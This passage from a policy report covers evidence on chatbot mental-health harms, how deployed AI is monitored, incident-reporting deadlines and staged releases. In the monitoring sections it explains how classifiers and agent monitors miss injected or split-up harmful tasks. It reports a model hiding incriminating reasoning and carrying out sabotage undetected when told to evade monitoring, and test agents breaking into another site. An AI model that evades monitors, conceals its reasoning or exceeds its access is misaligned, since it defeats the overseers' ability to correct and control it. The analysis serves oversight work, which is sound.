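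### Trials and surveys

Controlled trials are better at establishing causes, but those so far have been short. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

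British researchers obtained stronger evidence about the effects of a chatbot's personality by assigning it at random. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of an open-weight model to make some versions warm and eager for friendship and others cold and formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

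In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people given warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and after a month they were more interested in having AI companions in future. Among people who had only one conversation, the warm versions had no clear effect on that interest a month later. Companies typically train models on people's ratings of single conversations. Those ratings would favour the warm versions and miss the later effects.

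The warm versions had no measurable effect on participants' emotional health over the month. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that a chatbot designed to support wellbeing did help its users, so the effects probably depend on design as well as amount of use.

Trials of this kind can't rule out rare harm. With 1,000 people in each group, researchers could reliably detect an increase in a 1% risk only if the risk more than doubled. Four weeks may also be too short, since the median length of chatbot use was 12 months in the support group's accounts that gave one.

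Surveys cover more people but have trouble separating cause from effect. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Daily AI users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, according to Malay Mail (2026), but they may have turned to AI because they were depressed.

The same team then used earlier surveys to imitate a trial, following frequent and infrequent AI users over time and adjusting for differences between them. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) found no significant difference in later depression. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on a 27-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.94 lower to 0.59 higher. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, although only 16% of the original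 participants returned for the follow-up.

A few people could still be seriously harmed without much change in the average. If AI use raised the depression scores of one user in 1,000 by 15 points, the average would rise by only 0.015 points, far too little for this study to detect. The surveys ended in January 2025, before the GPT-4o sycophancy update, but the results came out in May 2026. By the time a careful study of one version of a chatbot is published, the provider may have replaced that version several times.

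The evidence so far suggests that chatbots have worsened delusions in some vulnerable people and have had little effect on depression in most users. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people chatbots have harmed.

### Social media and teenagers

Researchers still disagree about whether social media has damaged teenagers' mental health, even though Facebook had a billion users by 2012. The share of American high-school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36% in 2011 to 57% in 2021, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

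The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. He points out that the decline began as teenagers moved their social lives onto phones, that it affected girls more, and that it occurred in several countries at about the same time. He also thinks that studies comparing individual users with non-users underestimate the harm, because a teenager who stays off social media is still affected when all her friends are on it.

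Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed the book in *Nature*, replied that studies of individual teenagers mostly find small or mixed associations and that unhappy teenagers may use social media more. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing.

A harm can be important even if it explains that little of the variation. In the earlier example, where a product raised the risk of an illness from 1% to 1.1%, the product would explain only about 0.002% of the variation in who fell ill if half the population used it, but it would still cause 100,000 extra cases among 100 million users. A small association also doesn't show that any harm exists, because it could arise if heavy and light users of social media already differed slightly in other ways.

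Some of the best evidence for Haidt's claim that social media can cause harm comes from Facebook's early expansion. The site opened to one American college after another between 2004 and 2006, so similar students got access at different times. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared mental health surveys from colleges that got Facebook earlier and later. In 2022 they reported that its arrival had raised the share of students with depression by about two percentage points, from a base of about 25%. But the students were older than the teenagers in the current dispute, and Facebook then had no phone app and a much simpler feed.

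Governments have acted on social media before researchers agreed about its harms. Australia barred children under 16 from major platforms in December 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with American state attorneys general in August 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), though a settlement doesn't establish that its products caused the harm. Østergaard regards social media's 20-year lead over regulation as a warning about chatbots, but legal action has come sooner this time. Dozens of states sued Meta over young people's mental health in October 2023, more than 19 years after Facebook opened. Eight states brought many of the same claims against OpenAI in October 2026, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT.

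## What monitoring after release can detect, and how quickly

*Post-deployment monitoring* is the systematic observation of a released system and its effects in real use. Doctors who suspect that a chatbot has harmed a patient seldom see the conversations, but the company that runs a hosted model processes all of them, so it could notice many faults before any user complains. In the model of failures before repair, monitoring raises q, the share of failures that the maker hears about, without relying on user reports. It does little to detect harms that leave no trace in a conversation.

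Seven sources of information can alert a company to a fault. The delays below are rough estimates, based partly on the faults of 2025 and 2026 and partly on how each source works.

| Channel | What it receives | What it flags | Typical delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service metrics | Error rates, response times, amount of use | Outages and sudden changes | Minutes | Fluent wrong answers |
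| Automated classifiers | Messages and replies | Listed topics and behaviours | Seconds | Anything not on the list |
| Ratings and complaints | Whatever users choose to send | Obvious or annoying faults | Hours to weeks | Faults that users like or overlook |
| Summaries of use | Large samples of conversations | Common or growing patterns | Days | Rare events |
| Repeated tests | Answers to a fixed set of questions | Drops in performance | Days to months | Faults outside the questions |
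| Threat-intelligence teams | Suspicious accounts and outside tips | Organised misuse | Days to months | One-off requests, careful attackers |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, their own queries, logs that users share | Public or repeatable faults | Hours to years | Private conversations |

Service metrics are available quickly, but they don't measure whether an answer is true, so a server that returns a falsehood in half a second looks healthy. Some metrics even improve while a product is doing harm, as engagement on X did while Grok was altering photographs to undress the people in them.

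Repeated tests can detect a decline that users only vaguely sense, but they are slow when a fault affects few requests. If a fault lowers a model's pass rate from 70% to 67%, a company that runs 500 test tasks a day needs about four days of results before the drop reaches three standard deviations, assuming it knows the normal rate precisely. If the fault affects only 0.8% of requests, as Claude's misrouting did at first, the pass rate falls by only 0.56 percentage points even if every affected request fails, and the same tests would take about four months to detect the drop.

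### Three million false alarms a day

Classifiers are the only channel in the table that can check every message within seconds. Their main weakness is that they produce many false alarms when serious cases are rare.

If one message in a million is a serious case, a service with three billion messages a day has 3,000 serious cases a day. A classifier that catches 99% of them finds 2,970. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, it produces about three million false alarms a day, so only about one flag in 1,000 is real. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million harmless messages.

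If a person needs one minute to check each flag, a day's flags take 50,000 hours to check, or an eight-hour day for 6,250 people. The table compares three ways to reduce this workload, using invented but plausible figures.

| Method | Real cases a day | False alarms a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every flag | 2,970 messages | 3 million messages | 50,000 hours |
| Add a second automated check | 2,820 messages | 30,000 messages | 550 hours |
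| Check a random sample of flags | 48 messages | 48,000 messages | 800 hours |
| Group flags by account | 300 accounts | 110 accounts | 200 hours |

The second row assumes a slower, more careful model that confirms 95% of the real cases and dismisses 99% of the false alarms. This reduces the number of people needed to about 70, but only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. If it repeated a fifth of the first model's false alarms, 600,000 would remain.

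Sampling leaves most of the serious cases unreviewed, which is unacceptable if each one needs a response. It works much better for discovering a fault. A hundred reviewers would see their first real case after about ten minutes on average, and 48 cases by the end of the day. If those cases had a common cause, the company might have enough evidence to recognise it.

The account figures are based on the assumptions that each account sends 100 messages a week, that each malicious account sends ten serious ones, and that reviewers spend half an hour on any account with four flags in a week. An ordinary account very rarely collects four false flags by chance, but someone who keeps writing about an innocent topic that confuses the classifier will be flagged repeatedly. If a tenth of the false flags fell on 0.1% of accounts, reviewers would have more than 200,000 innocent accounts to check each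 week, instead of about 760. Waiting for a fourth flag also gives an attacker more time, and an attacker who uses many accounts may never get four on any one of them.

The 99% catch rate is hard to verify on live traffic because the 30 cases missed each day are among almost three billion unflagged messages. If reviewers read a million of those messages and found nothing serious, there could still be up to 9,000 missed cases a day, by the rule of three. A company can also test the classifier by planting examples, but only of problems it has already thought of.

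Real classifiers have improved quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the model already produces while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. A second check, which takes more computation, examines only the suspicious exchanges. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that the predecessor added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, while Anthropic puts the new system's addition at roughly 1%.

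At three billion messages a day, a rate of 0.05% would still mean 1.5 million flags a day. Anthropic can tolerate such a rate because the classifier blocks answers automatically, so a false alarm may deny a chemistry student an answer but takes none of a reviewer's time. Blocking can therefore prevent harm at a scale where human review is impossible, but the company can't learn from a blocked message alone that people have found a new kind of misuse.

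Staff can also miss a failure after a correct alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by AI agents in an internal test, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to suspicious activity on its own side on 20 July.

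### Clio and its successors

A classifier needs a definition of the problem it is meant to detect. To find problems that nobody has defined, companies can use a language model to summarise what people are doing.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an early system of this kind at Anthropic. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar for similar descriptions, and uses them to sort the descriptions into groups. A model then gives each group a title and summary and arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts can browse these without reading the conversations. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information.

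In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can sort ordinary topics, but not that it can find abuse someone has tried to hide.

Clio found some real abuse. In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier checking them one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after the October 2024 launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer, because it did not expect its testers to have foreseen every risk.

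Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to check Anthropic's classifiers. They had Claude rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Such errors could get the same account flagged repeatedly. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of conversations in a group devoted to unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it can't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

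Clio is cheap enough to use on a large scale: a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, processing 50 million conversations would cost about $24,000, and a pattern that appears in one conversation in a million would probably show up about 50 times. But Clio would also have to put those 50 conversations in a group of their own, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that its sorting is weakest on rare topics. They say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

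Privacy protection makes rare patterns even harder to see. If a company discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, an example threshold from *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a sample of a million can reveal only patterns that occur in at least one in 20,000 conversations. *CLIOPATRA* examines how someone could extract private information from Clio's summaries despite these protections, so there may be pressure to make the protections stricter. Anthropic turns off the minimum group size for safety investigations and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts, so its staff can see more than readers of the published summaries.

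Later tools apply similar ideas to AI agents, which take many actions during a task. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a system that ranks unusual behaviour for people to examine, without deciding whether it is misbehaviour. According to the paper, two other recent tools, Docent and Inspect Scout, need an investigator to have a particular behaviour in mind. The paper measures the system's success by how many actions a reviewer has to examine to find a confirmed problem. If the first confirmed problem is 200th on the list and each action takes five minutes to check, one reviewer will find it after about 17 hours.

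### Threat-intelligence teams and outsiders

Threat-intelligence teams investigate the people behind suspicious accounts. They are better than a classifier at recognising an organised operation because they can combine flags with payment details, account history and reports from other companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and surveillance.

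An investigator couldn't be expected to keep up with some of these operations. One group in the report stole 2,100 cloud access tokens, which work like temporary passwords, from 40 companies' systems in 34 hours, according to CyberScoop. A team that reviewed accounts once a week would probably have discovered the theft only after it was over.

The public record is a poor guide to how quickly these teams usually work. WDBO quotes Anthropic's warning that the published cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen from a larger number because it had enough detail about the attackers' methods. An account banned after its first suspicious request would leave little detail to study, so the sample probably overrepresents attackers who lasted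 longer.

Outside researchers have far less data than the company, but they can investigate and publish without its permission, as the counts of Grok's images and the audit of Claude Code's session files showed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) asks whether outsiders could use public information to detect an AI system operating beyond human control. It identifies nine kinds of observable trace, but considers the most reliable place to look to be the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. Most outsiders would therefore need help from companies that hold private data.

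### What practitioners told the US government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, has collected the problems people encounter when monitoring AI. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. More than 200 people attended the workshops, including staff of federal agencies, AI developers, companies that use AI and independent testers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme, and the team sorted extracts from the papers in the same way.

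They divided monitoring into six categories. The table adds one obstacle from each.

| Category | What it checks | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Live questions seldom come with known correct answers |
| Operations | Whether the service is consistent | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality results | Mostly unhappy users answer pop-up surveys |
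| Security | Whether the system resists attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Rules keep changing and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system helps people flourish | Few agreed measures of benefit exist |

Other obstacles affect all six categories. Practitioners lack trusted standards, and one participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Companies don't share enough information about their models or about incidents. Products change faster than people can learn to monitor them, and competition gives companies more reason to release quickly than to observe carefully. Monitoring also takes money, computing power and experts who are hard to hire.

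Human factors came up more often among workshop participants than in the literature, which Rao and colleagues suggest could mean researchers have neglected the subject. Such neglect would be consistent with the slow discovery of flattery and emotional dependence. But the comparison depends on who attended and which papers the team chose, and it doesn't measure which problems cause the most harm.

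The study collects practitioners' views and doesn't measure how well any method detects faults. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before some recent advances. For instance, participants complained about the cost of monitoring, and Cunningham and colleagues have since made one kind of classifier far cheaper. Monitoring AI agents is still expensive. OpenAI says that monitoring every use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools has a "significant compute cost".

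### Where the provider can't look

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information that monitoring needs: how businesses use a model, what happens inside the products they build with it, and what effects and incidents follow. Each kind is usually held by a different organisation. The model's provider might see a request to summarise a medical record, while the company that built the product knows whether a doctor used the summary, and only the hospital knows what happened to the patient. Rao and colleagues note that privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent these organisations from sharing their logs.

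Grouping flags by account also works less well when people use a model through another company's product. A single business account may carry messages from a million people. If it collects a thousand flags, the provider can't tell whether one person caused them all or a thousand people caused one each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that business customers can attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product. This works only for customers who attach the identifiers and can tell their own users apart.

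Some customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps none of their data. Software can still check these conversations as they happen, but the provider can't search them later. If it learns in June of a fault that began in March, it can't use those customers' March conversations to work out when the fault began or whom it affected. Anthropic excludes such accounts from Clio, and OpenAI says that its promises not to keep data mean it can't always explain why its monitor stopped a conversation.

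AI agents are harder to monitor because they can spread a task over many services. One service might receive a search for a company's employees, another a request for a login page and a third a bulk email. These could be parts of a fraud even if each looks innocent on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that users can combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful.

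OpenAI's monitor for Astra is designed to follow an agent's whole sequence of actions. It reads the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation, and can pause the work if it detects a serious problem. When requests arrive without an identifier linking them to earlier ones, the monitor can still check each one and send an alert, but it can't join them into a sequence or pause the conversation automatically. The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action first, so an agent can delete a customer's files before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI doesn't use this monitor on one older interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

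Open-weight models may have no provider monitoring their use. A cloud company may notice suspicious activity on the machines it rents out, but nobody outside can observe a copy running on a private computer. Developers can put hidden marks in a model's output to make it traceable, but determined users can often remove them from text. Users, victims or researchers therefore have to discover failures in privately run copies by noticing the effects.

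### Whether AI monitors find only what they are told to find

Optimists about monitoring can point out that AI can check far more messages than any team of people could read. A probe can scan three billion messages a day for little money, and a system like Clio can summarise a large sample of them. Sceptics reply that automated monitoring finds only what it was set up to find, so it misses the faults that most need discovering.

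The best results concern known dangers. Anthropic gave its classifiers a written list of what to allow and block. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the new system, testers found no single method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence about how the system handles weapons-related requests, but not about whether it would detect that Claude had become more flattering.

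Clio is the best counterexample to the sceptics' claim. It grouped accounts requesting the same keywords because they were similar, without having been set up to look for them, although a person still had to notice that the group looked suspicious. The sceptics' claim is stronger for faults that are both new and rare, because those don't form a group large enough to be noticed.

Recent tests also show that monitors for AI agents can detect one danger well and another badly. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested monitors on artificial records of agents at work. Monitors that assessed the content of a record did not generalise to cases of injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions for an agent to follow. Monitors that assessed the agent's actions were better at separating harmful records from harmless ones. But the monitors also flagged agents that had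 refused to do anything harmful. When a harmful task was split into smaller steps, those that assessed actions gave their first warning during the harmful part of the record in only 33% to 50% of cases. Such a monitor might eventually identify the right account but be of little use for stopping the harm.

A model can also learn to avoid detection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that monitoring can become unreliable if developers train a model on a monitor's scores, for example because the model's written reasoning becomes a less reliable guide to what it is doing. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

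OpenAI stresses that these findings come mainly from tests in which it asked the model to hide. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Astra probably did behave better, as OpenAI's other tests also suggest. But a model better at avoiding detection would also receive fewer flags, so the flag count alone can't show how much the behaviour improved.

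## Reporting AI flaws and incidents: who must be told and by when

People outside an AI company discover many of the faults in its models. The company can't start fixing these faults until someone reports them, and other companies whose models have the same faults may never hear about them. Governments have begun to require reports of the most serious incidents, but most other reporting is voluntary.

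### Where reports stall

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and public databases, and draws on consultations with 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited which flaw. Developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem, and some researchers give up and post their jailbreaks on social media. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

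Reporting forms range from seven fields, for security flaws at OpenAI, to 53 at MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI. A long form discourages people from reporting, but a short one may leave out what the developer needs. To track down a fault, engineers want to know the exact version of the model and whether the person used it on the developer's website or inside another company's product. For these details, most forms provide only a field for the model's name or an open text box.

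Reports also tend to stop at the first recipient. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors, even when the same flaw could affect the competitors' systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to exchange information about serious flaws and threats through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, could not tell how much they use the agreement. It also found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of those four companies or at xAI, though OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans for responding to AI incidents.

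### The legal deadlines

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for companies that signed it | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | 2 days | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
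| Same | Serious cybersecurity breach | Same | 5 days | Same |
| Same | A death | Same | 10 days | Same |
| Same | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Same | 15 days | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (main rules postponed) | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | National market surveillance authorities | Usually 15 days | The company becomes aware of the incident |
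| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Discovery |
| Same | Such an incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable public-safety authority | 24 hours | Discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | State Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Accounts differ |

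The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines for companies that sign the code of practice, a voluntary way to comply. These companies must report even if they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model led to the harm. They must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

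Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as AI used to screen job applicants or built into medical devices. When the Commission published its draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents (2025), it expected the reporting duty to apply from August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act, and the official text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so Article 73 will probably apply to few systems before then. Even after those dates, the Act will generally cover an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly.

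The same amendment gives some user reports more legal weight. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that can readily produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. These safeguards must include measures to correct misuse that people have observed or reported. Under this rule, a company in X's position during the Grok scandal would risk breaking the law if it ignored complaints.

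California's law has a much narrower trigger. According to the National Law Review, a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a model's parameters or a loss of control that results in death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. GPT-4o's flattery and Claude's misrouting would almost certainly not have qualified. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify either. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state published its next steps on mandatory standards in November, so these duties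 may soon change.

New York's deadline is much shorter, but it is less clear when it starts. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) gives companies 72 hours from when they determine that a critical safety incident has occurred, while CIO Dive describes the 72 hours as starting when the company learns of one. If a company investigated for three weeks before determining that an incident had occurred, its report would be due more than three weeks after the first warning under the first reading, but could be due within days under the second. Both descriptions predate the amendments that the governor signed in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services can make further rules, which could settle the question. Illinois has also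 passed a law that covers incident reporting.

### What a deadline can shorten

All these deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so they limit how long it can wait to report the incident, but not how long it takes to notice it. Suppose a fault starts harming people on the day of release and the company recognises it 200 days later. With a 15-day deadline, the authorities must be told by day 215. With a three-day deadline, they must be told by day 203, only about 6% sooner.

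The break-in at Hugging Face shows the same limit. OpenAI's agents began it on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI connected it with its own test on 20 July. If the EU code had applied, the five-day deadline would have been 25 July, two weeks after the break-in began. The alert that staff dismissed on 27 June would not have started the five-day period, because there had been no breach yet.

The deadline for reporting latent harm may never start. The EU code covers serious harm to mental health, but only if the company has reason to suspect that its model contributed. When an illness is common, a company can't tell from any single case whether a chatbot caused it, so it could review every case honestly and report none.

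A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of a problem could discourage it from looking for problems, since it has nothing to report until it finds one. The EU code partly guards against this by requiring companies to check media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and business customers how to report incidents. These requirements could directly shorten the time it takes to discover problems.

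A prompt report can also let an authority warn other providers, who can then check their own models before their users suffer the same harm. California's confidentiality rules may make such warnings harder. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain incident reports through records requests, and companies may redact trade secrets even from the copies that legislators see. The state will publish anonymised summaries each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, but these will come far too late to serve as warnings.

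### Public collections of incidents

Anyone can search two large collections of AI incidents without waiting for a government to publish them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, most of them based on news articles, and editors group articles about the same event into one entry. Each entry records the incident date and the publication date of each article. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically scans news reports and groups them into incidents and hazards, so its timeline largely follows press coverage. Both also have forms for direct reports.

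Calculating the discovery delay also requires the release date of the faulty version and the date when someone able to act recognised the fault. The choice of dates can change the result considerably. For Grok's edited photographs, a database that counted from the launch of the editing feature to the first complaints would show a delay of a few days and leave out the warning that watchdog groups had sent months earlier.

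The press also misses slow harms more often than sudden ones. Suppose ten faults take two days each to discover and ten others take two years each, so the average is about a year. If reporters cover nine of the faults found quickly and only one of the others, the average in the database will be about 75 days. Adding more entries wouldn't correct this unless the press covered slow harms as often as sudden ones. A rise in the number of recorded incidents is also hard to interpret, because it could come from more harm, wider use of AI or more interest from reporters.

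Official reports could provide better data if the forms required the right dates. The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), a draft form, has separate spaces for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the company realised it had to report it. An authority that also had the system's release date could calculate the discovery delay for each case. California's law is less helpful, because a report with only the items it requires would not show how long the fault had gone unnoticed. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model.

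### Proposals for disclosing AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., March 2025) proposed three changes to voluntary reporting: a standard report that any developer could use, legal protection for people who test models in good faith, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected. Researchers need the protection because testing a model's safeguards often breaks its terms of service, so someone who reports a flaw may lose their account or face a lawsuit.

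*FLARE-AI* turns the first and third ideas into a working form. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The system then produces a machine-readable report and lists the developers, agencies and databases that should receive it. The reporter decides whether to send it and to whom. By default, the system doesn't keep a central copy, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of reports on unrepaired flaws.

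Security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the problems they pointed out. It is still unknown whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, and the form can't make developers act on the reports they receive.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes another way to route reports, through a centre where organisations subscribe to the subjects that concern them. For example, Meta might follow reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency might follow reports of anything that affects cybersecurity.

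Sharing would help small providers most. In the model of failures before repair, a provider with three billion uses a day recognised a one-in-a-million fault after about seven days and 20,000 failures. A competitor with the same fault and a tenth of the use would need about 67 days to reach 20,000 failures. If the larger provider warned it on day seven, the smaller one would have had only about 2,000. But the larger provider would gain little and would be helping a rival, which is a good reason for a neutral centre to do the sharing.

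*From bugs to bypasses*, by AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, looks at how to adapt software practice for AI. According to Professional Security, it suggests principles for bounty programmes, which pay people who find ways past a company's safeguards, and disclosure programmes, which give them a place to report what they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies broadly welcomed the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched. They also warned that sorting through reports takes a lot of work, and that a company needs sound basic security first. Otherwise it may collect descriptions of bypasses that it can't handle properly, just as some volunteer maintainers couldn't properly handle the reports from Project Glasswing.

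### Where the comparison with software fails

A software vulnerability usually has a location in the code, and a good report lets the developer reproduce it. An AI flaw may be a rare, random output that the developer can't reproduce, and people may disagree about whether it is a flaw at all. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy. This covers flattery as well as break-ins, but a company may not accept that it had such a policy. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that companies differ considerably in whether they acknowledge AI-specific vulnerabilities. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting could reduce such disagreements, but only about jailbreaks.

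CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix them only partly, and can be expensive or make the system perform worse. Fable 5's new classifier, for example, stops most uses of the Amazon technique but also interrupts harmless programming. Software disclosure deadlines, such as Project Zero's 90 days, are based on the assumption that a fix will eventually make publication reasonably safe. If the fix is only partial, publishing the original method may still be unsafe, because it may help someone find a variation that works.

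The same jailbreak can work on models from several companies, even if they share no code. If one company fixes its model in a week and another takes three months, publishing the jailbreak after the first fix exposes the second company's users. Waiting for the slowest company leaves everyone else uninformed, and some companies may never respond.

Disclosure is simpler in one respect for a hosted model, because nobody has to wait for users to install a patch. Delaying public disclosure achieves much less for an open-weight model. It mainly gives businesses that run copies of the model time to add their own safeguards, and only if someone tells them about the flaw privately first.

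## Slowing, limiting and reversing a release

Reporting deadlines start only after a company has noticed a fault. The company can limit the harm before then by releasing the new version to a small group first, but it needs a quick way to restore the previous version to limit the harm afterwards. In the formula for failures before repair, m/q + upL, a small first group lowers u, the number of uses a day, and restoring the previous version quickly lowers L, the repair time.

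### The steps and the stopping rules

A typical staged release goes first to the company's own staff, then to invited testers, then to a small random share of ordinary users, and then to larger shares until everyone has the new version. Before each step, someone compares the new version with the old one on measures such as crashes, complaints and abandoned tasks. A *stopping rule*, written beforehand, sets out which results will halt the release.

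Staff can describe a fault precisely, and engineers can examine the staff's whole sessions, but people who build chatbots don't use them the way a lonely teenager does. Invited testers are volunteers, so they tend to be keener and more forgiving than most customers. A random share of users resembles the rest, so the company can attribute any large difference between the two groups to the new version.

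Companies write the stopping rule in advance partly because people who have worked on a release for months can easily explain away bad results. Another reason is that checking repeatedly, or checking many measures, produces false alarms. Suppose a company checks one measure every day for a week and stops the release if chance alone would produce a difference that large between the old and new versions less than 5% of the time. It would stop a harmless release about one time in six. If it checked 100 measures, at least one would almost always give a false alarm. To avoid this, it has to require a larger difference before stopping, which can let a small but real fault through.

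### What 1% of users can reveal in a week

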